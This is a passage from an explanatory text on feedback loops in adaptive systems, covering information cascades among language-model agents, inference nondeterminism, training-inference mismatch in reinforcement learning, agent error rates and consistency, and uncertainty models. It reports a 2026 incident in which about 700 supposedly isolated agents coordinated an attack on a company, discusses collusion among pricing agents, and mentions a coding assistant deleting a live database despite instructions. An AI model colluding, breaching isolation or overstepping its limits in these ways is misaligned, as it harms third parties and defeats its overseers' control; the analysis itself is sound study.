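These positions are more compatible than they sound. A firm can follow the same rule every day, do no harm on three days, and make a fall worse on the fourth because another program is selling without regard to price. The fast firms probably didn't cause the fall in the sense of starting it, but they may have caused it in the sense that it would have been much smaller without them. Their unchanged behaviour doesn't rule this out, since an emergent failure doesn't require any part to behave unusually. Settling the question would require rerunning the same afternoon without the fast firms, or with a selling program that slowed down as prices fell.

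The crash is also only indirect evidence about *adaptive* systems in the sense used here, because the published selling rule reacted to its inputs but did not itself change. The case shows that coupled feedback loops can fail together without any learning. If the programs had been retuning themselves from recent trades, each program's behaviour would also have influenced the rules the others used later.

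### Groups of language-model agents

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. They can influence one another without being retrained, because one agent's message becomes part of another's input. A shared record of messages also preserves past conditions, much as the thermostat's stored gain did.

The standard economic model of an information cascade shows how a group can be less accurate when its members read each other's answers than when they answer separately. Suppose that agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and can read the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If the first two agree, a sensible third agent should copy them even if its own evidence points the other way, because it is outvoted two to one. Its answer then adds no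 new information, so the fourth agent and everyone after it are in the same position.

The first two agents are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If they disagree, the process restarts with the next pair. A cascade therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%.

| Arrangement | Chance that the final answer is wrong |
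|---|---|
| One agent | 30% |
| Majority of 11 agents that answer separately | 8% |
| Long sequence of agents that read earlier answers | 16% |
| Majority of 101 agents that answer separately | Less than 1 in 50,000 |

A group of agents that communicate looks better than a single agent but worse than a group that does not communicate. A hundred agents answering in turn can agree on a wrong answer that rests on the evidence of only two. Real language models may not weigh evidence this way. Copies of one model may also share errors from the start, just as two flight computers on one power supply can fail together. In that case, even separate votes would be much less reliable than the table suggests.

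Claims about collusion need a similar control. If two pricing agents both charge far more than a competitive price, an experimenter should also test each against a rival whose price is fixed. An agent that charges just as much in that test sets high prices even when its rival cannot respond, so the high price does not come from the interaction between the two agents. If the price rises only when both can respond, their interaction causes the increase.

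An incident in July 2026 involved a much larger group. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the same attack on another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, examines the incident.

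The incident shows that the assumption of isolation between agents can fail, so tests of single agents cover less than they seem to if the agents can later find a way to communicate. The numbers alone do not establish how much of the behaviour was emergent, because many copies of one model in similar situations might start the same activity independently. Testing this would require running the same agents on the same tasks with no channel between them, and that comparison is missing. If about 700 still attempted the attack, the messages would explain their coordination but not their willingness to take part. A handful of attempts would suggest that most of the original participants joined because of what other agents had written.

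## Randomness and feedback in language models

Copies of one language model can give different answers to the same question even when they don't exchange messages. Some of this variation is deliberate, and some comes from rounding. Either kind is usually harmless alone, but a model's output can become its next input or its training data, and that feedback can turn small differences into large ones.

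### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score *zᵢ* for every token *i* in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*).

*T* is the temperature. The program draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5. At temperature zero, the program takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random, but the answers can still vary.

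### Rounding that depends on other users

A computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000 and 1,008 to 1,010. The order in which it adds three numbers therefore changes the result:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010.

This kind of addition is not associative. Real computers keep more digits, but the last ones can still depend on how the numbers are grouped, and a language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token.

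Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the order in which parallel processors finish is not the main cause of the variation, although many engineers blamed it. That order can matter when thousands of small processors add their results as they finish, but the calculations that produce a token rarely depend on it. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives the same result each time, down to the last bit.

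A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests varies. The server's routines split long sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the processors busy, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server.

| | Constant batch size | Changing batch size |
|---|---|---|
| **Order of addition fixed** | Same answer | Same answer |
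| **Order depends on batch size** | Same answer | Answer can vary |

The server as a whole is deterministic, because the same requests in the same batches would give the same answers, but it is functionally non-deterministic to each user, who cannot see the other requests.

The laboratory asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers continued by giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City". When the laboratory replaced the routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

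A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens almost tie for the highest score. It can then switch which token is chosen, just as a tiny change in angle switched an aircraft from turning right for an obstacle at +0.01° to turning left for one at −0.01°. The chosen token becomes part of the next input, so the answers can diverge further.

The fix makes the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed versions, which the laboratory had not fully optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) repeats the explanation and adds the fix to SGLang, another program for running language models. Neither the original fix nor the SGLang version makes the answers more accurate. A model with the fix that gets a fact wrong will give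 the same wrong answer every time it is asked in the same words, and slightly different wording may still change the answer.

### When rounding meets learning

A finished model has fixed weights, so by the definition used here it is not adaptive. Numerical precision seems to matter little for such a model. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a small model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The model scored 29.9% in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, 30.9% in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, and 28.4% in a 32-bit format.

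Reinforcement learning makes the model adaptive. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. For speed, developers usually use one program, an inference engine, to write the answers and another, a trainer, to calculate the updates. Both use the same weights but round differently. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens that one program gave a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.

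Let *μ* stand for the engine's probabilities and *π* for the trainer's. The trainer is supposed to average *R* × ∇log *π*(*y*|*x*) over answers drawn from *π*. Here *R* is the reward for answer *y* to question *x*, and ∇log *π*(*y*|*x*) is the change in the weights that makes the answer more likely. But the answers come from *μ*. The standard correction multiplies each term by the importance ratio

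*ρ* = *π*(*y*|*x*) ÷ *μ*(*y*|*x*),

which is the product of the ratios for the individual tokens. If the engine writes an answer twice as often as the trainer's probabilities imply, the answer counts half.

Without the correction, the error does not average out. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, A and B, and both earn a reward of −1. The trainer should leave their probabilities alone, because neither is better. But if the engine gives A a probability of 0.6 and the trainer gives it 0.5, A appears too often in the data and takes more than its share of the blame. The average push on A's score is

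*R* × (*μ*(A) − *π*(A)) = −1 × (0.6 − 0.5) = −0.1.

So A becomes less likely in the trainer. If the engine still uses the old weights, the gap widens and the next push is stronger. With a reward of +1, the push would have the opposite sign and the gap would close.

Most training methods subtract the average reward for each question, but this doesn't solve the problem because once an answer has gone wrong, its expected reward is below that average at every later token.

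In many systems the engine does use old weights, because sending it new ones after every update takes time. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, divide the mismatch for each token accordingly:

log(*π*ₙₑᵥ ÷ *μ*) = log(*π*ₙₑᵥ ÷ *π*ₒₗ𝒹) + log(*π*ₒₗ𝒹 ÷ *μ*).

Here *π*ₒₗ𝒹 is the trainer's probability with the engine's old weights, and *π*ₙₑᵥ is its probability with the current weights. The first term is the lag, which comes from the trainer's updates. The second is the rounding difference, which stayed roughly constant in the experiments. Bias in one update increases the next lag, and the larger lag adds bias to the next update.

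### Training runs that collapse

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. With no correction for the mismatch between the engine's and the trainer's probabilities, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as the mismatch jumped. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and also with no correction when the engine and the trainer computed exactly the same probabilities.

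Qi and colleagues designed a test in which a sound training method should approach 100% accuracy. They kept only the 1,460 mathematics problems that their starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so the model was capable of solving every one. They compared several methods in two number formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 covers a much wider range of values but has fewer digits, so the next number after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and 1.001 in FP16.

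| Method | Format | Peak training accuracy | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common method, uncorrected | BF16 | 73% and 84% in two software frameworks | Yes |
| GRPO with a capped ratio for each token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Yes |
| GRPO that drops answers with a large ratio | BF16 | 95% | No |
| FP16 for both engine and trainer | FP16 | 99% | No |

Changing the number format could affect training in other ways, so these results don't isolate the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) comes closer to isolating it by using VeXact, an inference engine that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. With a standard engine, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753. On separate competition problems,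 the model scored 0.067 with the standard engine and 0.534 with VeXact.

Rounding differences do little harm in a finished model, and training was stable without them, but training with them collapsed. This is a new failure mode in the sense defined earlier. It is also better evidence than the X-15 accident, because the experimenters could repeat the training without the rounding differences.

Training can deteriorate without the usual warning sign. In another VeXact comparison, with a standard engine, the reward was already falling during the first 700 steps while a common measure of how far the model had moved stayed almost flat. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, saw the mismatch between the trainer and the engine grow before every collapse and suggest using it as an early warning. The results are compatible because the flat measure compared the trainer's new probabilities with its own old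 ones and left out the engine.

### Rounding and old weights together

Li and colleagues also tested the two sources of mismatch separately and together. They trained a small model on number puzzles for 40 steps, three times for each setting. In one setting the engine used coarser numbers, in another it kept its starting weights throughout, and in a third it did both. The table shows how far the resulting model was from one trained normally, where 1 is the typical distance between two normal training runs.

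| Correction | Coarse numbers | Old weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 345 | 107 |
| Capped importance ratio | 0.74 | 4.50 | 3.91 |
| Score centring | 0.80 | 31.7 | 28.1 |
| Ratio and centring | 1.11 | 2.10 | 2.61 |

Score centring subtracts the average push caused by the difference between *μ* and *π*. In the two-token example, that push was −0.1. If we take 1 as the result with neither source of mismatch, the interaction *I* is about −250, −0.3, −3 and +0.4 in the four rows. So adding a second source did not generally make results worse than old weights alone. The −250 means little, because a collapsed model's distance from a good one is a poor measure of the harm, and the uncorrected model with old weights solved only 0.2% of the test puzzles, whether or not the numbers were coarse. Training runs of 40 steps could also miss slower effects.

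The experiment shows that a remedy for one source can fail against another. Score centring matched the 46.5% test accuracy of normal training when the numbers were coarsely rounded, but reached only 12.2% with old weights, so a developer who had tested it only on rounding would have been too confident in it.

### Competing remedies

Importance weighting is correct in principle, but the ratio for a whole answer is the product of thousands of token ratios. If each token's ratio is 1.001, the ratio for 5,000 tokens is about 148, and one such answer can dominate an update. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* therefore caps the ratio, which makes updates steadier but brings back some bias. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) tightens the cap for tokens the model is more confident about. This method had the best average score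 across five mathematics benchmarks on all three models tested.

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the collapse as a vicious cycle and proposes leaving out whole answers whose ratio is too extreme, though this discards data the model could have learned from. The correction that came closest to VeXact's results capped the ratio for each token and also rejected answers with a large total mismatch.

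Such corrections improve the trainer's version of the model, but users get the engine's version. After early updates with a standard engine, the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens had moved in the opposite direction to the one the reward implied, compared with none with VeXact. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that training should aim to improve the engine's version, since people use that one.

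Making the two programs agree avoids this problem. Switching to FP16 takes a few lines of code, but the largest number it can represent is about 66,000, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that numbers in very large models might fall outside its range. Matching the routines exactly, as VeXact does, is somewhat slower.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes as training proceeds, and so disputes the view that it is a fixed numerical fault. The paper stabilises training by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Li and colleagues likewise cite a finding that, with old weights, collapse depends on the learning rate multiplied by the weights' age.

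These explanations need not conflict. In the thermostat, the danger came from the product *bK*, and reducing either factor made the loop stable. Here, rounding introduces an initial error, and the learning rate and lag determine how strongly the loop amplifies it. Removing the error worked in the VeXact experiments, and weakening the amplification can work too. However, a lower learning rate usually slows learning and doesn't remove the mismatch between the engine and the trainer.

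### Do an agent's errors compound?

Feedback also occurs when a trained model is in use. An agent carrying out a long task reads its own earlier steps before choosing the next one. A common argument holds that long tasks are hopeless because, if each step goes wrong with probability *ε*, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366.

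Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps that an agent completes with probability *s*:

*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln(1 − *ε*).

A model with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement that hardly shows on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no self-correction, but each of these assumptions can fail.

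Suppose first that the per-step error rate is 0 for half of all tasks and 2% for the other half, rather than a known 1% for every task. The average is still 1%, but the chance of 100 steps without an error is now ½ × (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.566.

| Steps | Rate of 1% on every task | Rate of 0 or 2%, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.566 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.500 |

A ten-step test could hardly distinguish the two cases. In the second case, an agent that has completed 100 steps without an error probably has one of the easy tasks, so its chance of completing another 100 without an error is about 0.90.

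Errors can also depart from independence in the opposite way, when one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of many common words, each with an assigned number. At every turn the experimenters named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

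The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The largest models tested, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect after a correct history but were still less accurate after a faulty one. One possible reason is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text with many errors is likely to continue with another.

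When one error makes later errors more likely, the number of errors changes more than the chance of having none. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step until the first error and 10% after it. The chance of 100 clean steps is still 0.366, because the higher rate applies only to runs that have already failed, but the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 4.3. A tester who counted 4.3 errors per 100 steps and treated them as independent would put the chance of a clean run at about 1%. The clustering matters much more for a task that can succeed despite one or two errors.

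"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. This result comes from a simple task with only one addition per turn. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in more realistic tests, such as online shopping. Removing old answers from the history helped models without this kind of reasoning, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

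An agent that can repair its errors can keep its work mostly free of them over a long task. Suppose each step introduces an error with probability 1%, and an agent with an error in its work repairs it with probability 50% at each step. The chance that the work contains an error then settles at 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 2%, however long the task is. The formula for clean runs would give almost no chance of success after 1,000 steps because it counts even a repaired error as a failure.

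Agents recover well from some faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and most models completed nearly as many tasks as before. But a failed tool usually returns an error message, whereas an agent's own wrong calculation does not. Some errors also cannot be undone, even if the agent notices them later. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

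### Measuring consistency

An average success rate combines two very different kinds of agent. Suppose that one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, and another has a 60% chance on every task:

| | Same 60% of tasks every time | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| All five attempts succeed (pass^5) | 60% | 8% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 60% | 99% |
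| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

A developer can find out which tasks the first agent fails and avoid giving it those tasks. This doesn't work for the second agent, which has no fixed set of tasks that it fails. The second agent may still be more useful when someone can check its answers and have it try again.

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. It is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. They estimate *p* from five runs, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. By chance alone, an agent with a true success rate of one half on every task would score 0.2 on average.

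The study tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent serves airline customers in conversations of several turns. The study used only the 26 τ-bench tasks whose answers another group had verified.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but carry them out in a different order. Many also failed when the researchers reworded the instructions, which is surprising given how well they coped with broken tools. In the airline conversations, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

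Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that the variation would not come from sampling. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so some of their variation may still come from sampling. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes three causes of variation in agents that operate a computer: randomness in the model and its surroundings, unclear instructions, and differences in the agent's plan from one run to the next. Removing all the randomness would not clarify an instruction that has two reasonable meanings.

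Consistency also depends on the kind of work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 three more times on each of six scientific machine-learning tasks. Improvements from routine engineering, such as using a stronger existing model, reappeared in every run, while those that depended on a new insight varied more. The best run may be all that matters in this kind of research, so the variation does less harm than it would in customer service.

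### Do better models solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs separate attention even as models become more capable. They accept that a model that never fails would also be consistent, but point out that current models are far from that point and that researchers keep designing harder tests. Even a model with a 99% chance of success on every task has only a 36.6% chance of 100 successes in a row, by the same calculation as for an agent's steps.

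Some evidence supports the objection. In the running-total task, earlier errors did not affect thinking models. In a version of that task with many additions in a single turn, GPT-5, released in 2025, could handle 2,176 steps, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, managed no more than six. In the 2026 tests, newer models were also better at judging how likely they were to be right, but they were not consistently better at telling their successes from their failures.

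The main evidence against it is that overall reliability rose only slightly across 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

A simpler explanation may be that some of the small models were consistent because they kept failing the same tasks, and this possibility weakens the evidence. A model that always fails is perfectly consistent. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, even though the model has improved. Pass^5 is a better test of the objection because it can rise only when the success rate on a task rises.

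A fair comparison would use models with the same average success and test whether the more capable ones fail on a smaller, more stable set of tasks. Two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, are too few to answer that question, but they do show that average success cannot substitute for a measure of consistency in current models.

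## Mathematical models of combined uncertainty

One of the two agents that averaged 60% success always solves the same tasks, so its results are uncertain only to a user who doesn't know which tasks those are. This uncertainty is epistemic. The other agent's results vary by chance, which is aleatory uncertainty. A mathematical model should keep the two kinds separate and represent how one source of uncertainty depends on another.

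The National Research Council called for such models in 2014. The structured singular value covers combined errors in linear loops with fixed rules. For other systems, engineers choose among several methods:

| Method | What it represents | Dependence between sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level Monte Carlo | Unknown values and chance events | The engineer must specify it | A spread of estimated failure rates |
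| Polynomial chaos | A smooth response to random inputs | The standard form requires independent inputs | A formula that approximates the response |
| Interval Markov model | Steps between a finite number of states | The usual calculation ignores it | Bounds on a probability |
| Reachable set or barrier certificate | Continuous motion under limited disturbances | The calculation often loses it | Proof that no permitted case is unsafe |
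| Subjective logic | Beliefs held by people | The rule for combining opinions assumes it | A combined opinion |

Most of these methods can be compared on one invented example. A robot's sensing fails on a mission with probability *p*, which is between 0.01 and 0.05. If it fails, the robot tries to recover, and recovery fails with probability *q*, which is between 0.05 and 0.2. The mission fails with probability *pq*, which is between 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

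### Two loops instead of one

Monte Carlo simulation estimates a probability by running a model many times with random inputs. The two-level version has one loop inside another:

1. The outer loop draws a value for everything the engineer doesn't know, here *p* and *q*.
2. The inner loop holds those values fixed and simulates many missions, in which chance decides whether sensing and recovery fail.
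3. Each pass through the inner loop gives one failure rate, and the outer loop repeats the process to produce a spread of rates.

If *p* and *q* are independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges, 90% of the outer draws give a failure rate between about 0.0011 and 0.0076.

A simpler program would draw a new *p* and *q* for every mission and pool the results. It would give the correct average, 0.00375, but would treat ignorance as if it were chance. The robot has one true failure rate, and that rate applies to every mission. The difference matters to a company that plans 1,000 missions and keeps nine spare robots:

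| Failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of ten or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (lowest) | 0.5 | Practically zero |
| 0.00375 (pooled) | 3.75 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 (highest) | 10 | 54% |

Nine spares look like plenty based on the pooled figure, but if the true rate is 0.01, the company will more likely than not run out. Flying more missions doesn't average out this error.

The method has two main weaknesses. First, the analyst has to choose the outer distribution, and knowing that *p* lies between 0.01 and 0.05 does not justify assuming that all values in that range are equally likely. Second, the result is not a bound, because random draws rarely reach the corners. Only about one outer draw in 500 gives a rate above 0.0095.

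Rare failures also increase the computation the method requires. Estimating a failure rate of 0.0005 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 200,000 simulated missions, so 1,000 outer draws would need 200 million. Importance sampling reduces the number of missions needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving each of those runs less weight. Aerospace America (2017) reports that a team from the United Technologies Research Center and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this approach to find rare pitch failures in a rotorcraft flying through random gusts.

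### Replacing the simulation with a polynomial

When each simulation takes hours, an engineer can run it a limited number of times and fit a formula to the results. Polynomial chaos expansion does this for random inputs. (The name has nothing to do with chaotic systems.) It approximates a result *Y* as

*Y* ≈ Σ *c*ₐ Ψₐ(*ξ*).

Here *ξ* is the list of random inputs on a standard scale, each Ψₐ is a polynomial in those inputs, and each *c*ₐ is a coefficient that the engineer calculates from the simulations. The polynomials are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages zero. The coefficient of the constant term is therefore the mean of *Y*, and the variance is the sum of the squares of the other coefficients, each multiplied by the average square of its polynomial.

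For the robot, write *p* = 0.03 + 0.02*ξ*₁ and *q* = 0.125 + 0.075*ξ*₂, where each *ξ* lies between −1 and 1. The expansion is then exact:

*pq* = 0.00375 + 0.0025*ξ*₁ + 0.00225*ξ*₂ + 0.0015*ξ*₁*ξ*₂.

The last term is the interaction. Without it, the formula would give a failure probability of 0.0085 in the worst case and an impossible −0.001 in the best case. If the inputs are uniform and independent, the interaction accounts for only about 6% of the variance, which also follows from the Sobol indices.

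The number of terms grows quickly. For *n* inputs and polynomials of up to degree *d*, there are

(*n* + *d*)! ÷ (*n*! *d*!)

terms. A third-degree expansion has 10 terms for two inputs, 1,771 for 20 and 176,851 for 100. In 2017, according to Aerospace America, researchers optimised a model of a turbulent jet with one million uncertain parameters. A full third-degree expansion would have needed more than 10¹⁷ terms. They used "multifidelity" methods, which combine a few accurate simulations with many cheap approximate ones.

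Polynomials also fit sudden jumps badly. Suppose a safety system switches from off (0) to on (1) at the midpoint of an input's range. The third-degree expansion rises to 1.11 on one side and falls to −0.11 on the other, so some of its values make no sense as probabilities. With feedback, an expansion that is accurate at first can become inaccurate as the loop runs, because the error's degree grows. The thermostat multiplies its error by (1 − *bK*) at each step, so after six steps the error contains *b*⁶*K*⁶, a term of degree twelve.

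### Markov models with uncertain probabilities

A Markov decision process describes a system by its states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Computers can find the best policy by value iteration, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If the aim is to reach a goal, the computer gives the goal a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0. It then repeatedly replaces the value of each state *s* other than the goal with

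*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *V*(*s*′),

until the values stop changing. *V*(*s*) is then the highest possible chance of reaching the goal from *s*.

An interval Markov decision process gives each probability a lower and an upper limit instead of an exact value. To calculate what a policy can guarantee, the computer assumes that an opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst probabilities within the limits. For example, a robot's move might have three outcomes:

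| Outcome | Limits on its probability | Later chance of success | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 0.70 to 0.90 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Delayed | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Stuck | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The lower limits add up to 0.77, which leaves 0.23 to distribute. The computer first raises the worst outcome, "stuck", to its upper limit and then adds the remaining 0.10 to "delayed". The guaranteed chance of success is 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.79.

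A stochastic game explicitly models the opponent as one of two players, and it also includes chance moves. The reward an agent can guarantee depends on the rules of the game. In one example from Suilen and colleagues, the agent can guarantee a reward of 75 if nature, the opponent, has to choose the probabilities without seeing the agent's action, but only 55 if nature sees the action first.

PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers, programs that calculate such results over all the states instead of sampling a few paths. Both can handle basic interval models. For the robot's mission, they would give bounds of 0.0005 and 0.01, which hold for every combination of *p* and *q* in the two ranges and don't require an outer distribution.

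The accuracy of the bounds depends on the limits set for *p* and *q*. Suilen and colleagues describe how to derive such limits from data with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true probability is. To know *p* to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, an engineer needs data from about 4,600 missions. Knowing *q* to within 0.075 with the same confidence takes only about 330 recovery attempts, but if sensing fails on 3% of missions, collecting that many attempts takes about 11,000 missions. The calculation also assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout.

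### Two uncertainties that nearly add

Cámara, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) used PRISM to study the news site with an imprecise sensor and coarse rounding, in *Addressing the Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Software-intensive Systems*. Their model ran for 20 time units. They measured the accumulated gap between the true response time and the value the site had stored:

| Situation | Accumulated gap |
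|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Rounding to 30 ms | 217 |
| Sensor error | 380 |
| Both | 584 |

They conclude that different uncertainties can compound, because the combined gap is about 1.5 times the gap from sensor error alone. But by the earlier formula, the interaction is 584 − 217 − 380 + 0 = −13, so the joint effect is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate effects. This result is therefore not evidence that the two uncertainties amplify each other.

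The choice of measure may explain this. An accumulated gap counts each error in proportion to its size, whereas the harm in the example of the needless server came from crossing a limit. Counting wrong decisions in the PRISM model would test for that threshold effect more directly.

Cámara and colleagues also found the model checker awkward for this purpose. Their model had to represent time and response times in discrete steps, which introduced rounding beyond the rounding they were studying. All the variables had to be at the same level of detail.

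### What darkness rules out

The bounds of 0.0005 and 0.01 allow any *p* to occur with any *q*. If darkness affects both sensing and recovery, only some of those pairs can occur. Let *d* be the degree of darkness, from 0 in full light to 1 in full darkness, and suppose that *p* rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.05 as *d* increases.

| Effect of darkness on recovery | *q* in full light | *q* in full darkness | Range of mission failure |
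|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.0005 to 0.01 |
| Harder, because it uses the same camera | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0005 to 0.01 |
| Easier, because fewer people are about at night | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.002 to 0.0038 |

When darkness makes both problems worse, the bounds stay the same, but both extremes now occur. If half the missions take place in full light and half in full darkness, the average failure rate is 0.00525, which is 40% higher than the 0.00375 an engineer would calculate by multiplying the averages of *p* and *q*. When darkness makes recovery easier, the worst pair can't occur, and the highest possible failure rate falls by more than half.

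Standard interval calculations can't use this information because they require *rectangularity*, which means nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. For a common type of reward and limits that form a convex set, Suilen and colleagues report that calculating a policy's value takes polynomial time under rectangularity but is NP-hard without it. An engineer who ignores the dependence still gets a valid upper bound, because the larger set includes every pair that can occur. But the bound may be so high that a safe robot fails its assessment.

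A multi-environment model keeps the dependence by using a separate set of probabilities for each environment, such as light and dark. The robot isn't told which environment it is in, so the best policy may need memory. For example, a robot whose camera has failed twice in a corridor has some evidence that the corridor is dark, and can choose its next action accordingly. With independent limits of the kind described above, a policy without memory already achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. A model with independent limits can therefore understate the value of learning as well as overstate the danger.

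### Continuous systems and neural networks

A reachable set contains every state that a system could be in at a given time, for all permitted starting states and disturbances. If the set never includes an unsafe state, the system is safe in every permitted case, including combinations that no tester would think of. If the thermostat halves its error at each step and a draught then adds at most 0.2 degrees, an error of at most 1 degree becomes at most 0.7 after one step and 0.55 after two, and this upper bound keeps falling towards 0.4.

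Computers usually calculate a somewhat larger set than the true one, and ignoring how variables depend on each other can make it much larger. Suppose *b* lies between 0.25 and 1, and the thermostat has just learned its gain *K* = 0.5 ÷ *b*. The product *bK* is then always 0.5, but a program that stores only the separate ranges of *b* and *K* must allow any product from 0.125 to 2. The multiplier 1 − *bK* could then be as low as −1, so the calculated set grows by 0.2 degrees at each step without limit. This is a false alarm as long as the gain matches the room, but if someone closes a door during the day, the gain no longer matches and the danger is real.

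A barrier certificate avoids tracing the system's path. It is a function *B* that satisfies these conditions:

1. *B* is zero or negative at every permitted starting state.
2. *B* is positive at every unsafe state.
3. From any state where *B* is zero or negative, every permitted next state also has *B* zero or negative.

For the thermostat that halves its error, *B* = |*e*| − 1 works. An error of at most 1 degree is followed by one of at most 0.7, so an error that starts at or below 1 degree never exceeds 1. Unlike a Lyapunov function, *B* doesn't have to shrink over time.

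Neither method measures how likely a danger is. A state that the system might reach once in a million years counts as much as one it reaches every day. Failing to find a barrier also doesn't prove that the system is unsafe.

Neural networks make the calculation harder. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) explains that a network learns from a finite number of samples, while a stability condition must hold everywhere in the region. One remedy is an SMT solver, a program that either finds a point where the condition fails or proves that none exists. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that such exact methods can be hard to scale to many state variables and deeper networks.

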